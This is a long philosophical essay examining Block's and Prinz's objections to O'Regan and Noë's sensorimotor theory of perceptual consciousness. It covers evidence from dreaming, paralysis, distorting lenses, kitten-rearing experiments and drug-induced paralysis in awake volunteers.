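# Objections to the sensorimotor theory of consciousness: Block, Prinz, and the cases of dreaming, paralysis and the brain in a vat

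## What sensorimotor theory claims, and why Ned Block rejects it

The sensorimotor theory of consciousness is about what it is like to see a colour, hear a voice or feel a surface. According to the theory, such perceptual experience consists in the perceiver's practical grasp of how movement changes sensory stimulation. The psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë set it out in 2001, and Noë developed his own version, which he calls the enactive view, in *Action in Perception* (2004). Two of its critics, the philosophers Ned Block and Jesse Prinz, accept that moving about affects what people perceive, but deny that movement or bodily skill is any part of the experience itself.

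The disagreement matters most where the body is still, paralysed or missing. If bodily skill is part of experience, then dreamers, people with near-total paralysis, an imagined brain kept alive in a vat and any machine without a body all need a special explanation. They may not need one if bodily skill only causes experience.

### A tilted coin

O'Regan and Noë begin *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001) by arguing that finding a neural signature of consciousness would not explain it. Researchers had proposed several such signatures, including coherent oscillations at 40 to 70 Hz. Even if these oscillations correlated perfectly with consciousness, O'Regan and Noë argue, one could still ask why they should feel like anything when oscillations elsewhere in nature do not. They make the same objection to a traditional account of the differences between the senses,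 which goes back to Johannes Müller in the 1830s. On that account, seeing differs from hearing because the signals travel along different nerves to different regions of the brain. O'Regan and Noë object that this does not explain why activity in one region should bring colours with it and activity in another should bring sounds.

Their alternative starts from what a perceiver does. A round coin held face-on projects a circle onto the retina, and turning the coin flattens the circle into an ellipse. Seen from far enough away, the ellipse's short axis is cos θ times its long axis, where θ is the angle of the turn, so a 60° turn makes the short axis half as long as the long one. People with normal sight barely notice this change. O'Regan and Noë cite a patient, described by Hermann von Helmholtz, who was blind from birth with cataracts and, after gaining sight, was surprised that a round coin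 changed its shape so drastically. They propose that the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved relative to the other. The set is infinite, but the brain can extract laws from it. O'Regan and Noë call these laws, which relate movements to the resulting changes in stimulation, sensorimotor contingencies.

Some of the contingencies depend on the coin and others on the eye. Whatever a person looks at, the image shifts when the eyes turn, expands when the body moves forward and vanishes during a blink. Sounds do not change in these ways, though turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at each ear. Feeling a coin with the fingers involves no point of view or distance, and the lighting makes no difference. On this account, seeing a coin differs from feeling one because the contingencies differ, so there is no need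 to look for something peculiarly visual in the optic nerve.

The theory was also meant to explain how people can be visually aware of more than what reaches their eyes. In *Précis of Action In Perception*, Noë gives the example of a tomato on a table. Its far side sends no light to the viewer, yet it still seems visually present. Noë attributes this sense of presence to the viewer's access to the far side, which the viewer has the practical skill to bring into view by stepping to the side.

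Noë holds that we see that a tilted plate is circular, and that it also looks elliptical from where we are. Briscoe objects in *Vision, Action, and Make-Perceive* (2008) that the enactive account wrongly identifies an object's apparent shape with its flat, perspectival shape. Block's objection does not depend on which of them is right.

The knowledge in question is practical, since hardly anyone who can see a coin could state the cosine rule. The perceiver must also be using it now. Over a lifetime a person learns the laws of countless objects, but most of that knowledge goes unused at any moment. Seeing the coin means using the coin's laws. For visual awareness, O'Regan and Noë also require the perceiver to use what they see in thought, speech or planning. A driver deep in conversation adjusts to the red car ahead without noticing its colour, and becomes aware of the colour only when using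 it in one of these ways.

Some evidence for the theory comes from experiments with distorting spectacles. *Précis of Action in Perception* (Noë, 2006) describes an experiment, published by Ivo Kohler in 1951, in which a subject wearing prisms saw walls slant, trucks bend and houses topple. The light reaching his eyes was in sharp focus and carried full information, but the prisms had changed the relation between his movements and the stimulation that followed. Noë calls the result "experiential blindness", a failure to see despite intact sensation. Subjects who actively explored their surroundings came to see normally again, but taking the prisms off then distorted their vision again.

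This is good evidence that learned regularities of movement shape what people see, but much weaker evidence that those regularities are part of seeing. A brain trained on one set of regularities would mishandle input that followed another set, whether the training merely caused its visual states or was part of them.

### Movement, capacity or knowledge

The founding texts give more than one answer about how much movement the theory requires. Near the start of his précis, Noë gives three different conditions. He writes that what we perceive depends on what we do, or on what we know how to do, and then that it depends on what we are ready to do.

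On the movement reading, experience requires actual movement, so a viewer sees the coin only while moving the eyes, the head or the coin. The 2001 article invites this reading by making the animal's exploration of its environment a condition of vision. The reading also has some physiological support in experiments, cited by Noë, in which an image held still on the retina fades from view.

On the capacity reading, the viewer does not have to move, as long as she could move now if she chose. Block calls this being "poised to move".

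The knowledge reading doesn't require even that, only sensorimotor knowledge, an implicit grasp of how the coin's appearance would change with movement. O'Regan and Noë borrow an example from Donald MacKay that suggests this reading. A hand resting motionless on a bottle receives very little stimulation, yet the person feels a bottle because the nervous system is attuned to what would happen if the hand slid up to the neck or down to the label. Noë relies on the knowledge reading when he denies that his theory implies paralysed people are blind. He says they understand as well as anyone how moving the eyes would change the visual field.

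One clear case of experience without movement would refute the movement reading, and someone who has experiences while unable to move would refute the capacity reading. Refuting the knowledge reading requires someone who has an experience but lacks the relevant know-how, and such a person is much harder to find. Noë accepts that perception without the skills and the knowledge would undercut his view.

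So the knowledge reading is the safest, but it seems a brain could store know-how on its own. If know-how is enough, it is no longer obvious why the theory should mention the body at all. Noë answers that the skills may be available only to a creature with the right kind of body, and he concludes that a creature must have a body like ours to perceive like us.

### The charge of behaviourism

Block first attacked the theory in *Behaviorism Revisited* (2001), a commentary on O'Regan and Noë's 2001 article. He argues that they have revived behaviourism about sensory experience. Behaviourism, as he uses the term, is the view that two systems are mentally alike if and only if they have the same capacities and dispositions to turn inputs into outputs. If sensorimotor contingencies constitute the quality of an experience, then any two systems that share the contingencies must share the experience.

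Block then describes a person who, because of damage to the visual system, can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark, and who is paralysed and can control little more than blinking. So few visual contingencies remain that a programmer could write them all into an ordinary laptop. The theory would then imply that the laptop has the same experiences as the person. Block thinks there is no doubt that the person has some visual experience and the laptop has none. He concludes that experience depends on what goes on between input and output.

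Noë replies by appealing to the perceiver's knowledge. When someone says "Nein", a German speaker hears a refusal, while an English speaker, in a suitable context, hears a number. Their experiences of the same sound differ because they bring different knowledge to it. They will also be disposed to answer differently, but the experience does not consist in those dispositions. The 2001 article offers a second reply, since a laptop that merely runs through its contingencies does not use them in thinking or planning, and so fails O'Regan and Noë's condition for visual awareness. Either reply is enough to answer Block's laptop example as he describes it, but both appeal to something between stimulation and response, which is where Block said experience was.

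Block and Noë draw opposite conclusions from the experience of having half a ping-pong ball over each eye. Block, who suggests this as a way to simulate near-blindness, judges the experience no less vivid than ordinary sight, though much poorer in information. Noë holds that the person has visual impressions "bleached of content" and is in effect blind. They may agree about what the experience is like, but they disagree about whether a white haze counts as perceptual experience. Noë reserves that term for experience that presents a world. Block wants a theory of phenomenal character, or what an experience is like for the person having it, and there is something it is like to see a white haze. If sensorimotor knowledge only turns sensations into a view of the world, it leaves the feel of the sensations themselves unexplained, and explaining that feel was a large part of the 2001 article's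 purpose.

### Causes and constituents

Block returned to the subject in 2005 with a review of Noë's book in the *Journal of Philosophy*. He objected that Noë mistakes a cause of experience for a part of it.

A loaf of bread depends causally on the oven, which helps produce it but is no part of it, and constitutively on the flour, which is part of what the loaf consists of. Noë draws the same distinction with his own examples. Carrying a camera up a hill makes a difference to the photograph, but the qualities of the picture are independent of how the camera got there. A boxer's training is related to the punch in the same way. In his book, Noë argues that the ability to perceive not only depends on sensorimotor knowledge but "is constituted by" it, whereas many people think that moving contributes to seeing only as a cause.

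Block frames the dispute as one about the minimal supervenience base of perceptual experience. A set of physical facts is a supervenience base for an experience if fixing those facts guarantees the experience. The base is minimal if removing any part of it would leave too little to guarantee the experience. In a passage from the review that Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) quote in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Block describes the issue as what is, and what is not, a necessary part of a sufficient condition for perceptual experience. He takes Noë to include the skilled, active body in the minimal base, while he defends what he calls the orthodox view, that "nothing outside the brain is part of it".

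On the orthodox view, a human brain may in practice need eyes, muscles and a lifetime of handling coins to get into the state that goes with seeing a coin. But Block holds that if that state came about in some other way, the experience would come with it, even in a freestanding brain that had formed by chance. One can agree with him without dismissing the body's role in the mind. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that thinking can extend beyond the head into notebooks and other tools, but his *Spreading the Joy?* reviews a variety of arguments for extending consciousness in the same way and finds them flawed.

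According to Thompson and Cosmelli, Block distinguishes the total neural basis of an experience from its core, the part that makes it one particular experience rather than another, such as seeing a face rather than a house. The rest of the total basis consists of enabling conditions. Thompson and Cosmelli add that Block takes the core to be the minimal supervenience base. But the core functions only within a larger working system, so it does not seem sufficient by itself. The orthodox view is safer if it allows the basis of an experience to include as much of the brain as necessary, but nothing outside the skull.

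### Reaching for what one barely sees

An experiment on grasping gives Block's case some empirical support. He used it in his 2005 review and again in a published debate, O'Regan and Block (2012), *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"*. In 1997 the psychologists Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy presented people with rectangular blocks at positions from 5° to 70° away from the line of sight, and measured the gap between thumb and forefinger as each person reached for a block. The grip was about as accurate at 70° as at 5°, but conscious discrimination was roughly ten times worse at 70°. Block's explanation is that conscious vision depends overwhelmingly on the fovea, the small central area where the retina's receptors are densest, while the systems that guide action give more weight to the periphery.

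This is awkward for a theory that ties experience to the skills that guide action. Between 5° and 70°, the experience changes a great deal while the skill hardly changes, so something other than the skill must account for the difference. A defender can answer that other sensorimotor laws change over the same range and that these explain the change in experience. Block then asks which laws matter and why. If the defender picks them out by checking which ones vary with conscious experience, the defender has assumed what the theory was supposed to explain.

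The two founders have given conflicting answers. Noë does not discuss Goodale and Murphy's blocks in his précis, but he does discuss patients who can see objects but cannot reach for them properly, and others with the reverse problem. He says there that his view was never that seeing is *for* acting. It concerns our understanding of how movement changes stimulation, which is a different ability from using stimulation to guide movement. This distinction is fair, and it considerably weakens the objection from the experiment. The effects of movement on stimulation do differ between the centre and the edge of vision. Turning the eyes towards a coin at 70° reveals a great deal of detail, while moving them reveals little more about a coin already at the centre. If the theory is built on those relations, we can expect the edge of vision to look different. But Noë still needs to give Block a reason,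 independent of how things look, for counting these relations and leaving out the ones that govern the grip.

In O'Regan and Block, O'Regan replies that accurate grasping is itself part of what peripheral vision is like, as are stepping round puddles without looking down and passing through a doorway without knocking one's elbows. He holds that every law that the brain is tuned to and that affects behaviour helps to determine the quality of the experience.

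O'Regan's rule avoids the problem of selection, and it is partly right, since the edge of the visual field does not feel like a region of blindness. But it attributes too much to experience. Noë's précis describes a patient, D.F., who could not tell blocks of different widths apart, yet opened her finger and thumb to the right width when she reached for them. When she tried to show the width with her finger and thumb without reaching, her answers bore no relation to it. By O'Regan's rule, the width of the block should still contribute to what her seeing is like. O'Regan can reply that the quality is there but she is not conscious of it, because he treats the quality of an experience and the consciousness of it as separate matters. That reply is consistent, but it means that his theory of what seeing is like includes a quality that is like nothing for the person who has it.

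The experiment therefore counts against the idea that skill in guiding action fixes phenomenal character, but it does not refute sensorimotor theory as a whole. The remaining versions still need to explain which laws are relevant, and neither founder has done this well.

### Explanation and metaphysics

Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli think that Block has misread Noë, and they call his interpretation "off-key". Block treats the enactive view as a metaphysical claim about which physical facts fix an experience, whereas they read it as a framework for explaining perception. The explanation has two stages. The first is to describe perceptual experience correctly, as an interactive relationship with the world rather than an inner state caused by it. The second is to look for mechanisms that fit this description. On this view, those mechanisms cannot be specified without the body and its continuous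 exchange with the environment, so it would make little sense to confine the physical basis of experience to the brain.

The reply has some force as a point about method. A frozen brain state would reveal little about how people see coins, and a science that studied only such states would miss most of what perceivers do. But the reply doesn't adequately answer Block, because Noë does make the metaphysical claim that Block attributes to him. Noë explicitly says that sensorimotor knowledge constitutes the ability to perceive, and he contrasts this with the non-constitutive relation between camera-carrying and photographs.

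The first stage of the explanation also settles too much by describing perception as a relationship. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so any account of sunburn must include the sun, but a lamp could leave the skin in exactly the same condition. Perceiving may be similar. If perceiving a coin is by definition an interaction with a coin, then both the body and the coin are part of perceiving it, and Block can agree. The description does not answer his question, which is whether the same phenomenal character could occur without the interaction, as the same skin condition could occur without the sun.

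Thompson and Cosmelli go beyond claims about what explains consciousness and make the kind of claim Block was asking for, about what realises it. They argue that brain and body are so entangled that there are good explanatory grounds for including the body in the minimal system that realises consciousness. This claim needs support from the biology of brains and bodies, which they try to supply by asking what it would take to keep a brain working in a vat.

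Block's position, the orthodox view that an experience would occur whenever the right brain state did, however that state arose, also needs support. The grasping experiment cannot provide it, because everyone who took part had a working body and a lifetime's practice in using it. Better evidence would come from people who continue to have experiences while they are not moving or have lost the ability to move.

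## Dreaming: experience without matching surroundings or movement

Most vivid dreams occur in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when the muscles are largely paralysed, so a person can seem to run down a street while lying still in a dark bedroom. In *Dreaming and the place of consciousness in nature* (2002), Antti Revonsuo argued against O'Regan and Noë's 2001 article that their programme cannot plausibly explain why the sleeping brain regularly generates visual experience, almost always of being in a world.

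The objection can be set out in five steps:

1. Some dream experiences have the same phenomenal character as waking perceptions.
2. During these dreams, the sleeper makes almost none of the dreamed movements and has no contact with the dreamed surroundings.
3. So an experience can have that phenomenal character without the movement or the contact.
4. Experiences with the same phenomenal character have the same minimal supervenience base.
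5. So neither movement nor contact with the world is part of the base of waking perception.

The argument threatens the movement reading of the theory. It also threatens the capacity reading, because a sleeper cannot walk round a dreamed tomato. It does not threaten the knowledge reading, since people keep their know-how when they fall asleep. Most of the dispute is about steps 1 and 4.

### Noë's concession

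According to Prinz's *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (2006), Noë concedes that some experiences depend on the brain alone but insists that others depend on interaction with the environment. Noë places dreams in the first group, on the grounds that their content is very different from that of waking perception.

Prinz answers that dreams differ from waking experience mostly in narrative order. Their plots are incoherent, but their colours and shapes are often just like those of waking life, and some people with very detailed dreams say that dreaming is just like seeing. The strange plots show that rational thought depends on being awake, which is separate from how a colour looks.

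Studies of dream content suggest that some sensations are often missing from dreams. Touch and pain are usually rare, according to *Examining the association between depersonalisation traits and the bodily self*. Sounds are much more common. In *Quantifying auditory impressions in dreams*, Fosse and Larøi (2020) asked 13 people to pay attention to sounds in their dreams, and the participants reported them in about 94% of their dreams on average. But the absence of some sensations does not show that the others feel different than they do in waking life, just as the lack of pictures in a radio play does not stop the voices from sounding like voices.

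Noë might do better to distinguish waking perception as the kind of experience that the world keeps stable. A waking person who looks away from a coin and back again finds the same coin, whereas Block says that in his own dreams, turning his head is as likely to bring up a different object as another side of the same one. This difference is real, but it is between long stretches of experience. In O'Regan and Block, O'Regan grants that a very brief flash of retinal stimulation produces convincing visual phenomenology. If a moment of seeing can be that brief, a moment of dreaming could match it, whatever happened later in the dream.

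Prinz also asks what principle separates the experiences that depend on the brain alone from the rest. The principle cannot be that experiences of acting require real action, because people also experience acting in dreams. Experiences of partly hidden objects do not require real hidden objects either, because dreamed objects can hide one another.

This puts the burden of proof on Noë without proving step 4. Two experiences might feel alike and have different bases, as an oak table and a steel one can have the same shape. But the waking brain may already contain everything that was enough for the dream. If some brain state suffices for the look of a red door in a dream, and the same state occurs when an awake person sees a red door, the door adds nothing to the look. To avoid this conclusion, Noë would have to deny that the same state occurs. Block admits that early visual areas behave differently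 in dreaming and in seeing, but he says the areas underlying conscious experience are active in both. The argument depends on this claim about the brain as well as the claim that dreams are vivid.

### Tanks and electrodes

The first of Prinz's two further cases of rich experience without matching surroundings is the sensory deprivation tank. People float in liquid with their eyes, ears and chemical senses cut off, and some report detailed visual hallucinations. In *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, Prinz cites the physicist Richard Feynman's account and argues that the surroundings do not dictate what such people see. That seems right, and it counts against the idea that visual experience always needs present contact with what the person seems to see. But someone in a tank can still kick, feel the water and climb out, so the case does not count against the capacity reading.

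The second is the work of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who used electrodes to stimulate the exposed brains of awake patients during epilepsy surgery. Noë had dismissed brain stimulation as evidence, writing that it had only ever produced very simple sensations such as flashes of light. Prinz calls this completely false and lists patients' experiences of songs, conversations and views from childhood windows, which they described as more like reliving an event than remembering it. One genuine report of this kind would refute Noë's generalisation, but Prinz does not say how many of Penfield's patients gave one.

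Noë also objects that stimulation doesn't show that the brain is sufficient for experience. A running engine will drive a car only if other conditions hold, such as the car being upright. Prinz replies that no outside condition explains the results, since the same surgeon produced different experiences by moving the electrode. Moving the electrode explains why a patient heard a song instead of seeing a view, but both experiences may still have required a living body, which each patient had throughout. Penfield's results are therefore good evidence against a role for matching surroundings but weak evidence against a role for the body.

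### One law for red

In O'Regan and Block, Block makes a more specific objection from dreams, challenging O'Regan to name one sensorimotor law that holds for seeing, imagining and dreaming of red but not for green. O'Regan's theory seems to require such a law, but the laws it offers for red concern such things as how the light entering the eye changes as someone moves a piece of red paper, and a dreamer has neither the paper nor the light.

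O'Regan begins with the input to the senses. He says a red afterimage looks red because it excites the retina's colour receptors much as a red surface does. It also looks odd because it breaks other laws that real objects follow. For example, an afterimage seen against a sheet of paper appears to grow as the paper moves away. This explains afterimages well, but Block points out that it can't extend to dreams or deliberate imagining, which need no particular input to the eye.

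O'Regan's other answer concerns the brain, and he illustrates it with squeezing a sponge. After enough practice, the brain recognizes the relation between pressing and yielding, and O'Regan calls this being "tuned" to the law of softness. The brain stays tuned even at the end of a squeeze, when the fingers have stopped moving. In a dream, it can enter a similar state although nobody is squeezing anything. The law does not apply at that moment, but the brain has registered it as applying, and this determines how the experience feels. A dreamer's lowered standards of evidence may also help make the situation seem real.

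Block replies that O'Regan has changed theories. The common factor is supposed to be a law in waking life, but in dreams it is the brain state that normally goes with the law. "Law or brain state" is not a single thing that all experiences of red share. Block compares this with defining water as whatever either comes out of taps or has the same inner structure as what comes out of taps. In his view, all water shares the structure H₂O, and all experiences of red share the brain state. He adds that "tuned" is only a metaphor, since O'Regan denies that it means expecting, representing or being disposed to do anything.

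The charge of disjunction is unfair in one respect. A street map of Lisbon is a map of Lisbon because of its relation to the city, and it keeps that relation even in a drawer in Oslo. Similarly, "tuned to the law of red" could describe a single condition of the brain that waking and dreaming share.

On O'Regan's account, a dream is only a state of the brain while it is happening. The sensorimotor law helps explain how the brain came to be in that state and why the state counts as an experience of red, but nothing outside the brain has to obey the law during the dream. O'Regan has therefore accepted Block's view of what realises a dream. He still insists that the brain merely enables experience, and that dreaming resembles seeing because of the laws to which the brain is tuned. That is a claim about explanation, and to support it he would need to say which law the brain is tuned to in the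 case of red. He never does, and he admits that he is far from characterising redness completely.

Block can't explain redness either, and he concedes that nobody yet has the concepts to explain why a particular brain state feels as it does. His view has the advantage of covering all three cases without needing a law for each colour. He also gives an example that seems to involve no sensorimotor law. Most people who imagine rotating a capital D a quarter-turn anticlockwise and setting it on top of a J will "see" an umbrella, but it may make no sense to ask where the light on it comes from, or how it would change if they moved their heads.

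### Following a dreamed thumb

Block's claim that dreaming and perception follow different laws can be tested, at least for eye movements. In *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming*, LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018) recruited seven people who often had lucid dreams, in which dreamers know that they are dreaming. Once lucid, the participants were to signal by looking left, right, left, right. They then held out a dreamed thumb, moved it slowly in a circle or along a line, and followed it with their eyes. They did the same task awake, with a real thumb and with an imagined one.

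The comparison works because people's eyes follow a slowly moving object smoothly but usually jump when following an imagined one. Six participants completed 27 trials in their dreams. In the circle task, the share of time spent in smooth tracking was about 22 percentage points higher in dreams than in waking imagination. It was about 25 points higher with a real thumb than in waking imagination, and the difference between dreaming and seeing was not statistically significant. One participant finished the task in a lucid dream and then imagined the movement in the same dream. Her eyes tracked much less smoothly when she imagined it.

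The sample was tiny, and lucid dreamers may not be typical sleepers. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)*, a review, argues that signalling from a lucid dream almost always involves arousal from sleep. As evidence against this, LaBerge and colleagues recorded suppressed muscle tone and spinal reflexes during the task. In one trial, a participant also happened to dream of practising the task without realising that he was dreaming. His eyes made no jumps and tracked smoothly for 91% of the time, which is outside the range expected for imagination.

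This supports step 1 of the dreaming objection, since dreamed motion guides the eyes much as seen motion does. It also means Prinz and Block must be careful about step 2, because dreamers do move their eyes. But those eye movements do little to support the movement reading. That reading requires movements that change stimulation in the usual way, and turning closed eyes in a dark room does not bring a thumb into view.

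These findings give more support to the knowledge reading. If a dreamer uses the same practical grasp of the relation between gaze and a moving target as a waking person, that relation should survive in the dream, and it does. But LaBerge and colleagues suggest an explanation that Block could equally accept. Activity in the brain's motion-processing areas may become strong enough during REM sleep to drive the eyes because it has little sensory input to compete with.

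### Walking without having walked

A harder test for the knowledge reading is whether people dream of doing things they have never been able to do. O'Regan says a person can vividly imagine the softness of a sponge only after learning the relevant laws. People born paraplegic have never walked, so they cannot have learned the laws of walking that way.

In *Waking and dreaming*, Voss and colleagues (2011) compared the dream reports of people born paraplegic and people born deaf and mute with those of people without disabilities. They found no difference in form or content. According to *Hearing impairment and nightmares*, a review that discusses the study, the paraplegic participants described experiencing movement as often as the controls did.

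In a second study, described in Jarrett's *Paraplegics walk in their dreams* (2011), Marie-Thérèse Saurat and colleagues asked 15 paraplegic people, five of them paraplegic from birth, to keep dream diaries for six weeks. All five moved their legs in at least one dream, and one described walking to a nightclub to dance. Voluntary leg movements appeared in 38.2% of the whole group's dreams, compared with 28.7% for able-bodied people of similar ages.

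These findings count against any version of the theory on which a person must acquire sensorimotor knowledge by making the movement. A defender could appeal to either of two mechanisms proposed by Saurat's group. Humans might inherit a programme for walking, or they might learn about walking by watching others, through brain cells that respond both to performing a movement and to seeing it. The second explains cycling better, since an inborn programme for riding a bicycle is implausible. But on either account, the knowledge no longer has to come from using the body, and it becomes harder to distinguish from any other information in the brain. A more modest possibility is that a dream of walking draws on what the dreamer already knows. Someone who uses a wheelchair has seen streets pass at walking speed, and a diary entry about walking need not mean that the dreamer's legs felt as a walker's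 do.

More recent research on amputees suggests the opposite. In *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees*, Diers, Schredl and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in Germany who lacked a limb. Of 50 people born without the limb who had not had corrective surgery, 30% recalled dreams in which their body was intact. The figure was 31% for those who lost a limb before age three, between 53% and 56% for those who lost one between three and six, and 75% for a comparison group who lost one as adults.

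This is what we would expect on the knowledge reading if the relevant know-how comes from living in a particular body. But the evidence is not strong. Age at amputation explained only about 6% of the variation among the people who were born without the limb or lost it in early childhood. The participants reported their dreams from memory, and those born without a limb could not remember how their body had been in about 70% of their dreams. Even a firm result would show only that bodily history shapes dreams, a causal claim that Block and Prinz can accept. The 30% who dreamed of a limb they had never had are also a problem for the idea that such experience must come from personal practice.

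Research on people born blind is also inconclusive. Diers and colleagues cite work in which such people reported no visual experience in their dreams, but *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind*, a systematic review, describes studies in which some did and some could draw what they had dreamed. A drawing can show that a dreamer had a sense of spatial layout, but touch can also supply that sense, so the drawing cannot show that the dream was visual.

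### Is the dreaming brain on its own?

Noë also responds to the dreaming objection by suggesting that dreamers may be less cut off from their surroundings than they seem. In *Enactive or inactive?*, the philosopher Melanie Rosen (2018) considers this reply and his claim that dreams fall short of "full-blown" perceptual consciousness. She argues that the claim rests on an unjustified account of dreams. Dreams can replicate waking experience during inactive periods of sleep, she says, and nothing suggests that the less active ones are any less full-blown. If activity or outside contact were part of what makes an experience full-blown, dreams should become less so as the sleeper becomes less active and more isolated.

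Enactivists can respond by redefining experience. In *Dreaming the whole cat*, Clark describes a reply by Ward, who says that enactivists use a concept of experience on which it by its nature involves the world. Dreams and perceptions are then different kinds of thing, however alike they feel. But this reply has the same weakness as defining perception as a relationship with the world, because it doesn't address how experiences feel, which is what Block and Rosen are asking about.

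A better answer is to dispute the supposed facts about sleep. In *Predictive brains, dreaming selves, sleeping bodies*, Windt (2018) proposes that dreams are weakly embodied and lie on a continuum with the bodily illusions of waking life. Windt rejects the popular view that dreaming is a natural case of a brain in a vat, with most dreams unfolding independently of outward movement and stimulation from the body. In the rubber hand illusion, for example, a person watches someone stroke a rubber hand in time with strokes on their own hidden hand, and begins to feel the touch on the rubber one. The experience is false, but signals from the person's real body help produce it. Something similar may happen in sleep. Barkasi, in *Does what we dream feel present?*, discusses dreams that arise when the brain registers small muscle twitches.

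Windt's proposal is not enough to defend the claim that the body is part of what dream experience consists in, because a twitch could start a dream just as a noise in the street can. The proposal also allows that dreams vary a great deal, and Rosen's argument requires only that some unfold with little contribution from the body. But it does limit what the dreaming objection can establish, since a sleeper's brain still receives signals from a breathing, twitching body, and the paralysis lifts on waking. Dreams show that experience can occur without matching surroundings and without most of the movements it seems to involve, but not that it would survive a lasting loss of movement or the loss of the body itself.

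## Paralysis and locked-in patients: Prinz's argument that perception survives the loss of movement

Prinz argues that perception does not depend on motor skill, because people with long-term paralysis continue to see and hear. In *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, Prinz separates three claims that sensorimotor theorists might make. The first is that conscious perception cannot develop without movement. A stronger claim is that it can never occur without internal states that register how a perceiver could respond to a stimulus by moving. The third is that such motor responses, when present, are part of what the experience is like. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one could be false while another was true.

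### Learning to see

The best-known evidence for the developmental claim comes from an experiment on kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They reared the kittens in darkness and brought them into a lit room for three hours a day. One kitten walked about in a harness, and its movements carried along a second kitten, which hung in a cradle and could see the room but not control where it went. After ten days, the active kitten's vision was normal, but the passive one did not blink at approaching objects, had trouble guiding its paws by sight and did not avoid a visual cliff, an apparent drop in the floor.

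Prinz replies that the passive kitten was not blind. Once free, it walked around and responded to objects, though clumsily, and it soon recovered. It had never had the chance to learn that a rapidly growing shape is an approaching object, or how to aim a paw at something it saw. He adds that nobody has replicated the experiment, and he suggests that the two kittens may have had exactly the same visual experiences.

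They may have, but the experiment cannot show that either. A kitten that ignores a cliff may see the drop without knowing what it means, or it may not see the drop as deep. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases.

Prinz's more useful evidence comes from a 2002 study by Rivière and Lécuyer of young children with spinal muscular atrophy, a congenital muscle-wasting disease. The children had never moved around on their own, but their visuospatial abilities matched those of healthy children. This is strong evidence that a child does not have to crawl or walk to see space properly, but weaker evidence that no movement is needed. The disease usually spares the eye muscles, and a child who can look from one toy to another can learn how looking changes the view.

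### Are people in inverting lenses blind?

To support the stronger claim, that perception always needs sensorimotor skill, Noë argues that people in distorting spectacles, such as the subject of Kohler's prism experiment, are experientially blind. In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, Prinz calls this description clearly false. People wearing inverting lenses never report being blind, and when they throw something in the wrong direction, they use what they see to correct the next throw. While they stand still, they see normally, except that the scene is inverted. When they move, they see double images and their surroundings seem unstable. Prinz suggests that the brain constantly forms images of what is about to appear, and that the lenses make these predictions wrong. A mistaken image may then overlap with the real one, which would explain both effects.

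Kenneth Aizawa, who also defends the orthodox view, discusses the same evidence in *Understanding the embodiment of perception* (Aizawa 2006, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2007). He points out that someone who can recognise the distorted objects is perceiving them. He also argues that even real experiential blindness would fit the view that sensorimotor skills merely help to cause perception.

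Noë's defenders reply that his critics have taken the word "blindness" too literally. Keefer (2009), in *Defending Noe's Enactive Theory of Perception*, points out that Noë describes the condition as a "disruption or disorganization of content", which allows for some visual experience. Keefer seems right about what Noë meant, but this reading weakens the evidence. If disrupting a person's sensorimotor skills only makes vision disorderly, the lenses show that those skills help to organise what people see, but not that people need them to see at all. Nivedita Gangopadhyay, in *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010), concedes that the objections expose limitations in Noë's theory but argues that they do not refute a close interdependence of perception and action.

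It is also unclear what changes when people get used to the lenses. Noë believes that things come to look normal again. Prinz thinks people may simply learn to reach in the right direction. He compares them to someone combing their hair in a mirror, who reaches easily for their own head although the reflection still looks as if it is in front of them. He also cites brain studies that found the crucial changes in the cerebellum and parietal cortex, which he associates with the body, rather than in visual cortex.

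### Damage to the motor system

If perception required motor responses, damage to the systems that produce them should impair it. Prinz says he knows of no damage to any brain system involved in motor control that causes blindness, and he gives several examples:

- Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the commonest form of motor neurone disease, destroys the nerve cells that control movement but leaves perceptual consciousness intact.
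- Land and colleagues (2002) described a woman whose eyes had been immobile since birth because of a condition affecting the eye muscles. Her vision was relatively normal.
- Damage to the parietal cortex can disrupt visually guided action, the control of eye movements and attention to several objects at once, but it does not make people blind.

These cases are not equally strong. Most people with ALS moved normally for decades before they fell ill, and the disease does not erase what they learned. The woman who had never moved her eyes could still learn how movement affects vision by turning her head, which also shifts the image on the retina. Parietal damage is a better test because it affects areas that connect seeing with acting. But someone who cannot attend to several objects at once may see the world differently, even if they are far from blind. The case therefore counts against the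 claim that all visual experience depends on these areas, though they may still affect its character.

### Awake under a paralysing drug

Aizawa draws on experiments in which researchers used drugs to paralyse fully awake volunteers. The drugs stop nerve signals from activating the muscles, including those used for breathing, so a machine has to ventilate the volunteers.

Topulos, Lansing and Banzett published one such experiment in 1993. According to a passage quoted in *How Thinking is Not Like Dancing* (2010), complete blockade caused no observable impairment of consciousness, sensation, memory or thought. The volunteers answered questions promptly, noticed when the experimenter misunderstood them, and later accurately recalled events in the room. *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* describes another experiment,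 in which three fully conscious people received more than 2.5 mg of atracurium per kilogram. The researchers measured how breathless they felt as the carbon dioxide in their blood rose.

People who can answer questions while paralysed must still have some way to signal. Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011), in *Visual experiences during paralysis*, avoided this problem by interviewing their six volunteers afterwards. They gave each one 20 mg of cisatracurium, and within about five minutes a leg muscle stopped responding to stimulation of its nerve. Electrodes detected no eye movements and no activity in the muscles of the head or around the eyes. An investigator held the volunteers' eyelids open with a soft probe.

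All six volunteers reported vision that seemed normal, although one had some blurring from contact lenses that had moved and another noticed parts of the scene partly fading. An image held perfectly still on the retina disappears. Whitham and colleagues explain that the other five saw no fading because nobody had clamped the volunteers' heads, and the faces and hand-held light they looked at were not quite still. The volunteers' vision may therefore have depended on small changes in stimulation, but they did not have to produce those changes themselves.

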